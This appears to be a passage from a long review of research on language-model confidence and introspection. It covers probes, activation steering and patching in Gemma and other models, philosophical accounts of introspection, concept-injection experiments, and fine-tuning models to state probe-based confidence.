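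A linear probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 on a kind of error it had not been trained on. The models' replies, however, gave almost no sign of the errors. Without extended reasoning, none of the models hedged on any of the 258 problems tested. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave only two values, and Goel and colleagues report that the error rates at those values were indistinguishable.

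However, the probe detects a wrong step, while the stated confidence concerns the final answer. The wrong steps lowered accuracy by at most eight percentage points in the models without extended reasoning, so a well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence by only about that much. The models' larger fault is that they did not hedge, although they were right only 23% to 31% of the time even on clean problems.

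The same probe did no better than chance at predicting which corrupted problems a model would fail after solving the clean version, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. This is weak evidence that the activations lack such information, because few answers can have changed from right to wrong and the researchers had trained the probe to detect corruption, not failure. When they had the model redo the corrupted step whenever the probe flagged it, the share of problems flagged fell from almost all to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. A signal that a probe detects almost perfectly may therefore have little to do with how confident the model should be.

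### Closed models

Outsiders can't train probes on models such as GPT-5, Claude or Gemini because the developers don't release the activations. They can still compare wording with consistency, as Liu and Cohan did, or compare stated confidence with correctness. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made the second comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using tasks that included checking facts and spotting deception or unsafe plans. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. The level of agreement among human raters predicted whether their most common answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64. Stated confidence in these models is therefore informative but far from a reliable way to find errors.

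Relabelling lowered ECE when Shi and colleagues pooled the datasets, but ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A single correction works well only if the scale is wrong in the same way on every task, and here the error seems to vary with the task.

These results can't show whether the closed models' activations contain information that their stated confidence lacks. Results from an open model suggest that access to activations might not help much in practice. Shi and colleagues used probes and other methods based on the model's internals to decide when to accept Qwen3.5-9B's answer and when to accept the human raters' answer instead. The gains varied between datasets, and no method consistently did better than using only the model or only the raters, whichever was more accurate.

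## How a stated confidence is produced inside the model

Comparing a probe's estimate with a model's stated confidence shows how far the two disagree, but not where the stated confidence comes from. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for its source by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B, one of the company's open models.

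Explaining a stated confidence requires knowing when the model computes it and what it reflects. The model might compute confidence only once a prompt asks for it, or it might do so while processing the answer and store the result. On a first-order account, the signal that selects the answer also determines the confidence, so a stated confidence would be a readout of token probability. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the finished answer, which draws on partly different information. The terms "first-order" and "second-order" come from research on decisions in people and animals. When the model computes confidence doesn't determine what it reflects, since a model could store its token probabilities for later or make a fresh evaluation on request.

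### The post-answer position and the rating position

Gemma first answered a set of trivia questions. For each question, a new prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and then the instruction to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the next token began the rating. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

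The two most important tokens in the experiments are the line break directly after the answer, called the post-answer position, and the final colon, called the rating position. The last activation at the rating position determines the first token of the rating. The activation at the post-answer position can't depend on the request for a rating, because the request comes later in the text. If that activation contains a confidence estimate, the model computed the estimate before seeing the request.

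In the experiments, the model rereads its answer rather than writing it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the same text produces the same activations whether the model writes it or reads it. But the text before the answer was different. The original prompt began with the confidence instructions, while the later one began by mentioning an earlier answer by the model, which may hint that an evaluation will follow.

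### Steering

The researchers first steered the model at one token and one layer at a time, with a vector $v_l$ and a strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde h_{l,t}=h_{l,t}+\alpha v_l$$

The vector is the average activation over 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" minus the average over 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply represent the difference between right and wrong. It was scaled to 3% of the usual size of an activation, with $\alpha$ set to 2 or 5. Subtracting the vector tested for the opposite effect.

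Steering at the post-answer position moved Gemma's confidence ratings up and down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the rating position, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break, which served as a control, had no effect. This is the pattern expected if a confidence estimate is already present at the post-answer position. If Gemma computed its confidence only on request, steering there should do nothing, because there would be no estimate for the vector to change.

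Intervening at the last token of the answer also worked. But the activation there represents part of the answer itself, so the effect could come from changing the answer's content. Kumaran and colleagues therefore concentrated on the line break.

### Patching and ablation

The researchers used patching to test whether the activation at the post-answer position, a line break, is enough to produce a rating. They took 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the input representation of every answer token with an average over other answers. Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. They then repeated the run with the original activation restored at a single token and layer. If the model has to compute the rating from the answer itself at the rating position, restoring the line break's activation should not raise the rating, because the answer is still corrupted.

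Restoring the layer 25 activation at the post-answer position recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token's activation recovered none. Restoring late-layer activations at the rating position recovered nearly all of it, but both hypotheses predict this because those activations feed directly into the output.

Ablation tests whether the rating depends on an activation. The researchers replaced the activation with its average over 50 highly rated and 50 poorly rated answers, which removes information specific to the current answer. Ablating the post-answer position partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25, while ablating the control token had no effect. If Gemma computed confidence only when asked for a rating, ablating the post-answer position should not have changed the ratings. Since neither patching nor ablation had a complete effect, Gemma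 probably also produces ratings in other ways.

### Swaps between questions

Another possible explanation for the patching result is that the activation at the line break holds a summary of the answer, which the model evaluates at the rating position when asked for a rating. Restoring the activation would then restore that summary, not a stored estimate of confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the post-answer activation holds confidence or only content by moving it from one question to another. They replaced the activation of a highly rated answer with one from a poorly rated answer, and vice versa, without changing the text of the question or answer. For comparison, they also swapped activations between answers with similar ratings. If the activation holds only content, every swap should disrupt the rating by about the same amount. If it holds confidence, the rating should move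 towards that of the answer the activation came from. The ratings did move in that direction, by more than they changed in the comparison swaps, and the effect was largest at layer 26.

However, the swap doesn't quite exclude the alternative. The rating would move in the same direction if the transplanted activation summarised a different question and answer, and the model evaluated that summary at the rating position. The steering result is better evidence against the alternative, because averaging over 25 answers removes most of what is specific to each one.

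### Blocked attention

The researchers also blocked attention between chosen tokens, as Cheang and colleagues did, to stop information passing from one to the other. They used both the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the rating, and a much shorter one that asks for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking an irrelevant route, from the control token to the rating position, changed about 10% of ratings, so only larger effects are informative.

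| Prompt | Blocked route | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Question and answer to rating position | about 10% |
| Long | Post-answer position to rating position | no effect beyond the control |
| Long | Post-answer position to all later tokens | 20% |
| Long | Last answer token to all later tokens | 50% |
| Long | Last answer token to all later tokens except the post-answer position | 20% |
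| Long | Whole answer to all later tokens | 70% |
| Long | Whole answer to all later tokens except the post-answer position | 40% |
| Short | Question and answer to rating position | about 10% |
| Short | Post-answer position to rating position | about 21% |
| Short | Answer to post-answer position | about 20% |

With the short prompt, the route is fairly clear. Information moves from the answer to the post-answer position around layers 22 to 28, and from there to the rating position around layers 30 to 36. The rating position doesn't seem to get information directly from the question or the answer. With the long prompt, blocking the step from the post-answer position to the rating position had no effect, presumably because the information can also travel through the tokens in between.

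Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the experiments rule out computation on request, but the experiments do so only for the rating position. In the long prompt, many of the tokens between the answer and the rating come after the request for a rating, and they can also attend to the answer. When only the post-answer position could attend to the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed, so those other tokens seem to contribute. The researchers call stored confidence the dominant but not the only route.

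Most of the results held for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for ratings from 0 to 100, and for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching or swapping activations at the line break after the answer affected the rating, but ablating them had no effect. Information about the rating built up along the chain of reasoning, and the last token of the reasoning predicted the rating about as well as the line break did. When the line break's activation was missing, the model could apparently use information from the reasoning to produce the rating.

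### Token probability and the stored estimate

One test of the first-order account is how well token probability predicts Gemma's ratings. Six measures of the answer's log-probabilities (the average, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activation at the post-answer position explained a further 38%.

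A second test targeted the activation at the colon before the answer. This activation produces the probabilities for the first answer token, so changing it should change the stated confidence rating if the rating is a readout of those probabilities. Steering, patching and ablating it had no effect on the rating. A probe on this activation predicted about 20% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 75% at the post-answer position in the same test.

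These results count against a simple first-order account, but the separate evaluation does not predict correctness better than token probability does. The AUROC was 0.75 for the answer's average log-probability and 0.71 for stated confidence. Gemma's rating contains information that token probability lacks, but much of it may not be about whether the answer is right.

Probes could also decode both correctness and stated confidence at the control token and elsewhere in the prompt, where steering had no effect.

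### An accuracy direction and a confidence direction

The experiments on Gemma show how the model produces a rating, but not why the rating is often wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) propose that models represent their accuracy and their stated confidence separately. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters, using three prompts. In the first, they asked the model only for an answer. In the second, they asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem but not to solve it, and in the third, to give the rating and then solve the problem.

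To measure accuracy, the researchers had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activation at the end of the answer-only prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's target is therefore the same kind of quantity as P(IK). In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy after the questions were grouped into bins. A second probe predicted the stated confidence from activations under the confidence-only prompt. Both probes predicted their targets well, but the cosine between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

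Miao and Ungar also computed directions by subtracting one average activation from another, such as the average for low stated confidence from the average for high. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the accuracy and confidence directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence.

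The name is too strong. The prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they report using activations from the end of the prompt throughout, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal of the directions therefore seems to come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from solving it.

### Steering the rating towards the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. To build a steering vector for stated confidence, they asked the model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 versions of the prompt, most of which told it to be cautious or confident. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. Adding different amounts of this vector moved Llama's average confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. For each new question, they used the probe's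 estimate of accuracy as the target confidence and chose the amount of steering that produces that confidence on average.

| Model | ECE before steering (percentage points) | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The researchers conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Calibration improves greatly, but the researchers, rather than the model, connected the internal estimate to the stated rating. They trained the probe on the accuracy of thousands of sampled answers and then used steering to force the rating to match its output. Printing the probe's estimate would have improved calibration by a similar amount. The experiment shows that the activations contain a good estimate of accuracy and that steering can control the rating, but it doesn't establish that the model could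 have used the estimate itself.

The cautious and confident versions of the prompt produced much of the variation in ratings, so the vector that separates high from low ratings may partly represent the model's obedience to an instruction as well as its own assessment.

### Orthogonal directions and correlated readings

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a genuine evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar find it nearly orthogonal to accuracy. This looks like a contradiction, but a right angle between two probes doesn't mean that their outputs are unrelated. If $u$ and $v$ are the weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

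$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{corr}(u\cdot h,\;v\cdot h)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

The cosine leaves out $\Sigma$, so it ignores how the activations vary. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and they correlate at 0.8. One probe reads the first coordinate, with $u=(1,0)$, and the other reads the second, with $v=(0,1)$. The weight vectors are at right angles, but the two readings still correlate at 0.8. If the second probe instead has $v=(-0.8,1)$, the cosine is −0.62 but the readings are uncorrelated.

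The cosine between two directions also depends on how researchers compute them. In the same example, cases with a high first coordinate also tend to have a high second one, so the difference of averages points along $(1,0.8)$ for the first coordinate and $(0.8,1)$ for the second. These two directions have a cosine of 0.98, although the regression weights for the same two quantities have a cosine of 0. This may partly explain why Miao and Ungar found a cosine below 0.04 with one method and 0.26 with the other. A low cosine is also normal in a space with many dimensions. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

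Miao and Ungar anticipated this problem and tested for correlation directly. They took the five directions that best predict accuracy and the five that best predict stated confidence, then searched for the combination of each set whose readings correlate most. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and most layers were between 0.23 and 0.36. After they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, a probe for stated confidence still explained 96% to 99% as much variance as before. The two signals are therefore correlated in these models, but much less than in the example with 0.8. These results support their view more strongly than the cosine does.

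Even so, the two papers measured different things. Gemma rated an answer it could read, and the stored estimate appeared after that answer. Miao and Ungar's models rated their ability to solve a problem with no answer in view, so their prompts have no post-answer position. Miao and Ungar also fitted their two probes under different prompts. Their main analysis used base models about a quarter of Gemma's size, while Gemma was a chat version.

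Results from Gemma itself fit with both papers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a follow-up to the study of stated confidence, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether Gemma would accept its answer as correct, and another to predict the share of sampled answers that were correct. The cosine similarity between the probes was 0.007. The researchers take this as confirmation that the two signals are independent, but a near-zero cosine doesn't establish independence. They also found that the post-answer activation helped predict whether Gemma would change its answer, even after they controlled for the share of correct samples. A signal about a particular answer can evidently coexist with a signal about the question.

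The papers differ on what causes overconfidence. If Kumaran and colleagues are right, a rating could accurately reflect the stored evaluation and still be wrong because the evaluation is poor. Miao and Ungar think that a good estimate exists but the rating doesn't reflect it. One way to decide between these explanations would be to steer along the accuracy direction and see whether the rating changes. Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction.

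### Confidence that ignores the answer

Another possible cause of overconfidence is that a model's stated confidence depends too little on its answer. Miao and Ungar cite Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), who used attention patterns and gradients to trace what influences a model's confidence rating, identified this "answer-independence" as a cause of overconfidence, and proposed fine-tuning to correct it.

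Gemma's ratings do depend on the answer. In the follow-up study, the researchers replaced its answers with wrong ones written by another model. Gemma's average confidence was 0.31 for plausible wrong answers, 0.12 for answers that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 0.06 for answers from an unrelated field. These substitutes are a fairly easy test, however. Gemma's own mistakes are answers that it gave a high enough probability to generate, and its confidence may differ much less between those and correct answers.

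### Detecting and correcting errors

The follow-up study also tested whether the stored estimate affects anything besides the rating. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. In a separate prompt, it reread each answer, replied "Y" or "N" to whether it was correct, and then gave a second answer. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

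A first-order system can reject its own answer as probably wrong without any second evaluation, for example when that answer has a probability of 0.3 and each alternative has less. The researchers overlook this when they argue that such a system can't detect its errors at all because the answer it chose always has the highest probability. Their data are better evidence for a second evaluation than this argument is. Among wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence did (0.74).

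A probe at the post-answer position predicted these rejections even better, at 0.96. Part of its lead over stated confidence may be due to noise in Gemma's ratings, which came from an earlier run and were limited to ten phrases. In the study of stated confidence, ratings of the same answers in two runs correlated at only 0.63. The probe also predicts what Gemma will output a few tokens later, which is easier than predicting whether the answer is right.

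Predicting which errors Gemma could fix was harder. Among the 856 wrong trivia answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer was right with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and the other output measures were close to chance. The probe did better (0.86) when the task was to judge how two sentences relate. The trivia result supports only a modest version of the paper's claim that the activation encodes whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself.

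The researchers repeated the patching experiment with the yes-or-no question, measuring error detection by $d'$, which is 0 when the replies don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Corrupting the answer lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer position (the line break) at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, about 74% of the way back. But ablating that position alone had no effect. Ablating the last answer token severely impaired error detection in early and middle layers, and ablating both positions impaired it further in some middle layers. The line break thus seems to hold a copy of information that the last answer token also carries, and this copy seems to be sufficient but not necessary for detecting errors.

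### Declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence also affects the decision to answer. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, were given 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then the same questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time and answered 69.1% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. The probability it had given its answer in the first round was a much better predictor of whether it would decline than the difficulty of the question.

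The researchers used steering to change how often Gemma declined to answer. They built the steering vector from cases in which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and cases in which it preferred its answer only slightly. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest setting against confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting in favour of it.

The researchers defined the vector by the gap between answering and declining, so it may represent a preference for answering as much as confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so that shift is close to being the decision itself and can't show that the choice depends on a separate estimate of confidence.

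A correlation across all four models is more informative on that point. The researchers collected stated confidence before the models had the option to decline questions. It helped predict which questions a model would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The decision to decline therefore seems to draw on something reflected in stated confidence but not in token probability.

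The researchers also probed Gemma's activations just before it answered. The activations explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% in its token-probability confidence, but they predicted correctness only weakly (AUROC 0.59). Whatever information about correctness they held beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict when Gemma would decline (AUROC 0.51).

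## Whether a model can consult its own internal signals

The estimate that Gemma stores after an answer affects both its confidence rating and its decision to reject the answer, so at least some internal information reaches its reports. Whether this counts as introspection (roughly, learning about one's own states by looking inward) depends on how the term is defined.

### A report caused by the state it describes

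In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They call this a lightweight conception because it leaves out the direct, privileged access to one's own mind that many philosophers attribute to people. It fits better with a rival view, that people work out what is in their own minds much as they work out what is in other people's.

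Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two cases involving Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process, which supposedly included having "read the poem aloud several times". Since Gemini can't read aloud, they conclude it was most likely imitating human writers' accounts of their work. In the second, the model judged whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. They count correct answers as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affects the text and the model bases its judgment on the text.

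Gemma's confidence ratings plausibly meet this definition. Changing the stored estimate changes the rating, so the rating depends causally on the estimate. The rating must also describe the internal state accurately, even if the answer is wrong. An overconfident rating could therefore still meet the accuracy condition if the stored estimate was too high by the same amount.

### Access that an outsider lacks

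Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition of introspection is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his temperature caused it, but anyone in the room could have learned this the same way.

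They therefore define introspection as a process that gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. The process may still make mistakes.

To test the temperature case, Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge their own temperature. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence. The researchers ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting.

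In a second experiment, the models judged the temperature used to generate sentences, some their own and some from the other models, all produced at clearly low or clearly high settings. They were no more accurate than chance, and no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. Because these reports aren't accurate, they fail even the lightweight definition.

Temperature is an unfavourable test, however, because it acts only on the model's final scores and can affect later activations only through the tokens it helped to select. A model could in principle compare those tokens with the probabilities it gave them, which an outsider can't see in the text, but the results show no sign of this. A correctness signal, by contrast, is already in the activations, so a model's failure to report its temperature is weak evidence about whether it can report its confidence.

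Researchers have also compared models with outsiders on properties other than correctness. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) studied whether models could predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Song and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models have privileged access after fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for correctness, where Kadavath and colleagues found only a slight advantage for the model over an outsider and Xiao and colleagues found none.

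The condition on computation also means, oddly, that a probe can determine whether a model's stated confidence counts as introspective. Applying a trained probe takes one weighted sum, far less computation than generating a rating. If the probe reads the internal signal more reliably than the rating reflects it, the rating isn't introspective under this definition, however the model produced it. The definition leaves unclear whether the computation used to train the probe should count, or whether the probe's training labels are special knowledge.

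Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, avoid this problem by comparing the model with an observer who sees only its input and output texts. The model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity from its internal states but the observer can't recover it reliably from the texts. They used this standard to test whether models can control their activations. An earlier study had reported such control, but it let models choose their words freely, and a model can then raise its score on a probe for morally good sentences just by writing something kind.

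Aoki and colleagues therefore had four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, computed from its activations by a probe for a property such as positive sentiment. They told the model to maximise the score but not what it measured. In other sessions, the score rewarded the opposite property or was random. On the sentiment data, the probe's output at the middle layer rose over the session under all three kinds of feedback, including random scores. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets.

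This test is demanding because the model has to find by trial and error which feature of its activations matters, and it has no obvious way to vary them. A model could fail the test and still be able to report a state it is already in.

### Philosophical objections and a defence

Zakharova (2025) argues in *Missing the Subject* that the lightweight account misses what makes introspection distinctive. The first of three arguments is that introspection takes time and requires the same subject throughout, but a language model has no psychological continuity. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and different steps may run in different data centres. A model's talk about itself may therefore resemble the diary of a fictional character, which can be detailed even though no such person exists.

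The second argument concerns mistakes about who has a given state. Someone who feels a pain may misjudge its cause, but can't be right that there is a pain and wrong about who has it. A model that infers a temperature from text can make this kind of mistake, because the same text could support the same judgment about another system. Finally, Zakharova objects that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so a definition based on self-monitoring and control of behaviour is far too broad.

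The first argument would rule out introspection in current models regardless of what happens in their activations. It seems too strong when applied to confidence in a particular answer. A person with severe amnesia can say how sure they are of something they have just said, and that ability doesn't appear to depend on a continuous life story. The second argument depends on the claim that models' reports come from public text, and experiments can test that claim.

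Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may introspect, and may even do it better than people. They reject five objections:

- Training data contains no direct route to knowledge of the model itself.
- A model's knowledge is static, while mental states change.
- Reinforcement learning distorts what models report about themselves.
- Models themselves deny having inner experience.
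- Models only mimic language and don't understand it.

The contrast between static knowledge and changing states has little force against confidence reports, because activations change with every input and Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's confidence ratings without retraining it. The worry about distortion is more serious, since chat training worsens the calibration of a model's token probabilities, but a distorted report can still depend on an internal state.

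Cappelen and Dever also suggest that models could become better introspectors than people by developing better theories of mind. Under Song and colleagues' definition, this would count as introspection only if a model could use its theory to learn more about itself than an outsider could learn with the same or less computation.

### Concepts inserted into the activations

An experimenter can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by putting a known state into the model. Lindsey (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and is caused by the state it describes, without relying on text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state before saying so. For example, if an intervention makes a model complete "I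 am thinking about" with "love", the sentence may be true, but the model need not have registered anything about its own state.

Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly.

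Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the model). In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just pushing it towards agreement. The success rate fell sharply without the explanation. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

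Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a model assessing its own answer. He forced an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the word's vector into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional, sometimes with an invented reason. Injecting it after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's judgment therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, which an observer can't read in the text. That counts against Zakharova's claim that such reports rest on public information. But the model also wrongly claims the word as its own, a kind of mistake she thinks genuine introspection excludes.

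Later studies have reproduced the detection result in models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports modest detection rates and no false positives across different prompts and dialogue formats. Base models lacked the ability, which appeared during later training, particularly training on preferences between pairs of replies. Lindsey's base models had also failed, mostly because they often reported injections that had not happened.

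Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the experiment in large open models and reached the narrower conclusion that models could detect something unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things. Lindsey's data partly fit this conclusion. Random vectors, which stand for no concept, led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials when they were strong enough.

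A detector of unusual activations would be of limited use for judging whether answers are correct. Any correctness signal would arise in the model's own processing rather than being inserted from outside, and a confidently wrong answer may involve no unusual activations. The experiments show that some information from the middle layers can reach a model's reports, but they don't show that information about correctness does.

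### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, try to separate the part of an activation that a model can report from the rest. They define the reportable part by its effect on later words. For each layer $l$, they measure how a small change in the activation at one token changes the last layer's activation at that token and all later ones, then average over 1,000 prompts:

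$$J_l=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. Multiplying $J_l$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores, gives one vector per token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the vector for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to say "soccer" now or later. The average matters because a direction might produce the word in one prompt by accident. Gurnee and colleagues call a representation verbalizable if it is built from these vectors. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these vectors, typically up to 25, can reproduce with no negative weights. This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

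The paper's title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues test, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the J-space has a similar function. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They computed a vector for each item by Lindsey's method, without using $J_l$, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. They then replaced one item's vector with another's, using only the inside part or only the outside part, at equal strength. A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify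 the animal as a spider, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

| Experiment | Variance inside the J-space | Success, inside part | Success, outside part | Outside part, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering through an unspoken step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the first row, success means that the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and in the second, that the new answer was the most likely output. The last column shows what remained when the researchers stopped the part outside the J-space from changing the relevant J-space component in later layers. Most of a concept's representation thus lies outside the J-space, but that part affects these answers mainly through the J-space.

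The result in the first row is partly true by construction, because the researchers identified the J-space by its effect on words. The second row's result is more informative, because the model never outputs the intermediate concept.

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently, the swap did not affect the information about the language that guided the model's writing.

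Information can also enter the J-space when a question requires it. Given a text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking the number of characters. The vectors for numbers were inactive while it did this. When the researchers asked for the line width, the number vectors became active and the model answered 46. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

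These cases separate two reasons why a report might leave out an internal correctness signal. The signal could be in a form that never reaches the words the model produces, or the usual request for a confidence figure could fail to bring it into the J-space. One could test this by splitting a correctness probe's direction into the parts inside and outside the J-space, steering with each, and measuring the effect on stated confidence. A negative result would need careful interpretation, because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also worked poorly for swapping number words in simple questions, and many confidence ratings are numbers.

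### Training a model to state its internal confidence

If a model doesn't report the signal, researchers can try to train it to. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), Kale trained predictors outside the model, although the title suggests training the model itself. Kale first trained a probe on activations from after the model had answered, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's output from activations recorded before the model began to answer.

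In five open models, the best probes had better calibration and ranking than the models' stated confidence, both before and after the answer. After the answer, their AUROC was higher by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. A second predictor recovered much of the calibration gained by waiting for the answer, but the models' stated confidence did not change.

Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the probe's estimate. They had a reasoning model write 20 responses to each training question from TriviaQA, each with a stated confidence from 1 to 100. They then replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score and left the reasoning and answer unchanged. In one response, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed the confidence to 66. Another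 model checked that the wording of the reasoning still fit the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model from the same family on the edited responses.

For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions. Giving every response to a question the same average probe score reduced ECE on those three sets slightly further, to 0.099. Training on responses with their original confidence figures left the model nearly as miscalibrated as before, so the improvement came from the probe's scores.

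One comparison suggests that the trained model relies on its own activations. When Xi and colleagues replaced the probe's scores with the share of the model's answers that were right, the new labels estimated accuracy better, but the model trained on them was less well calibrated. They suggest that a model can learn to state what its activations encode, but can only memorise the rest. This is plausible, but the probe had read the activations of a different model from the one trained to state its scores. The two models belong to the same family and probably represent many questions similarly, but the trained model may have learned partly to predict the scores from the kind of question.

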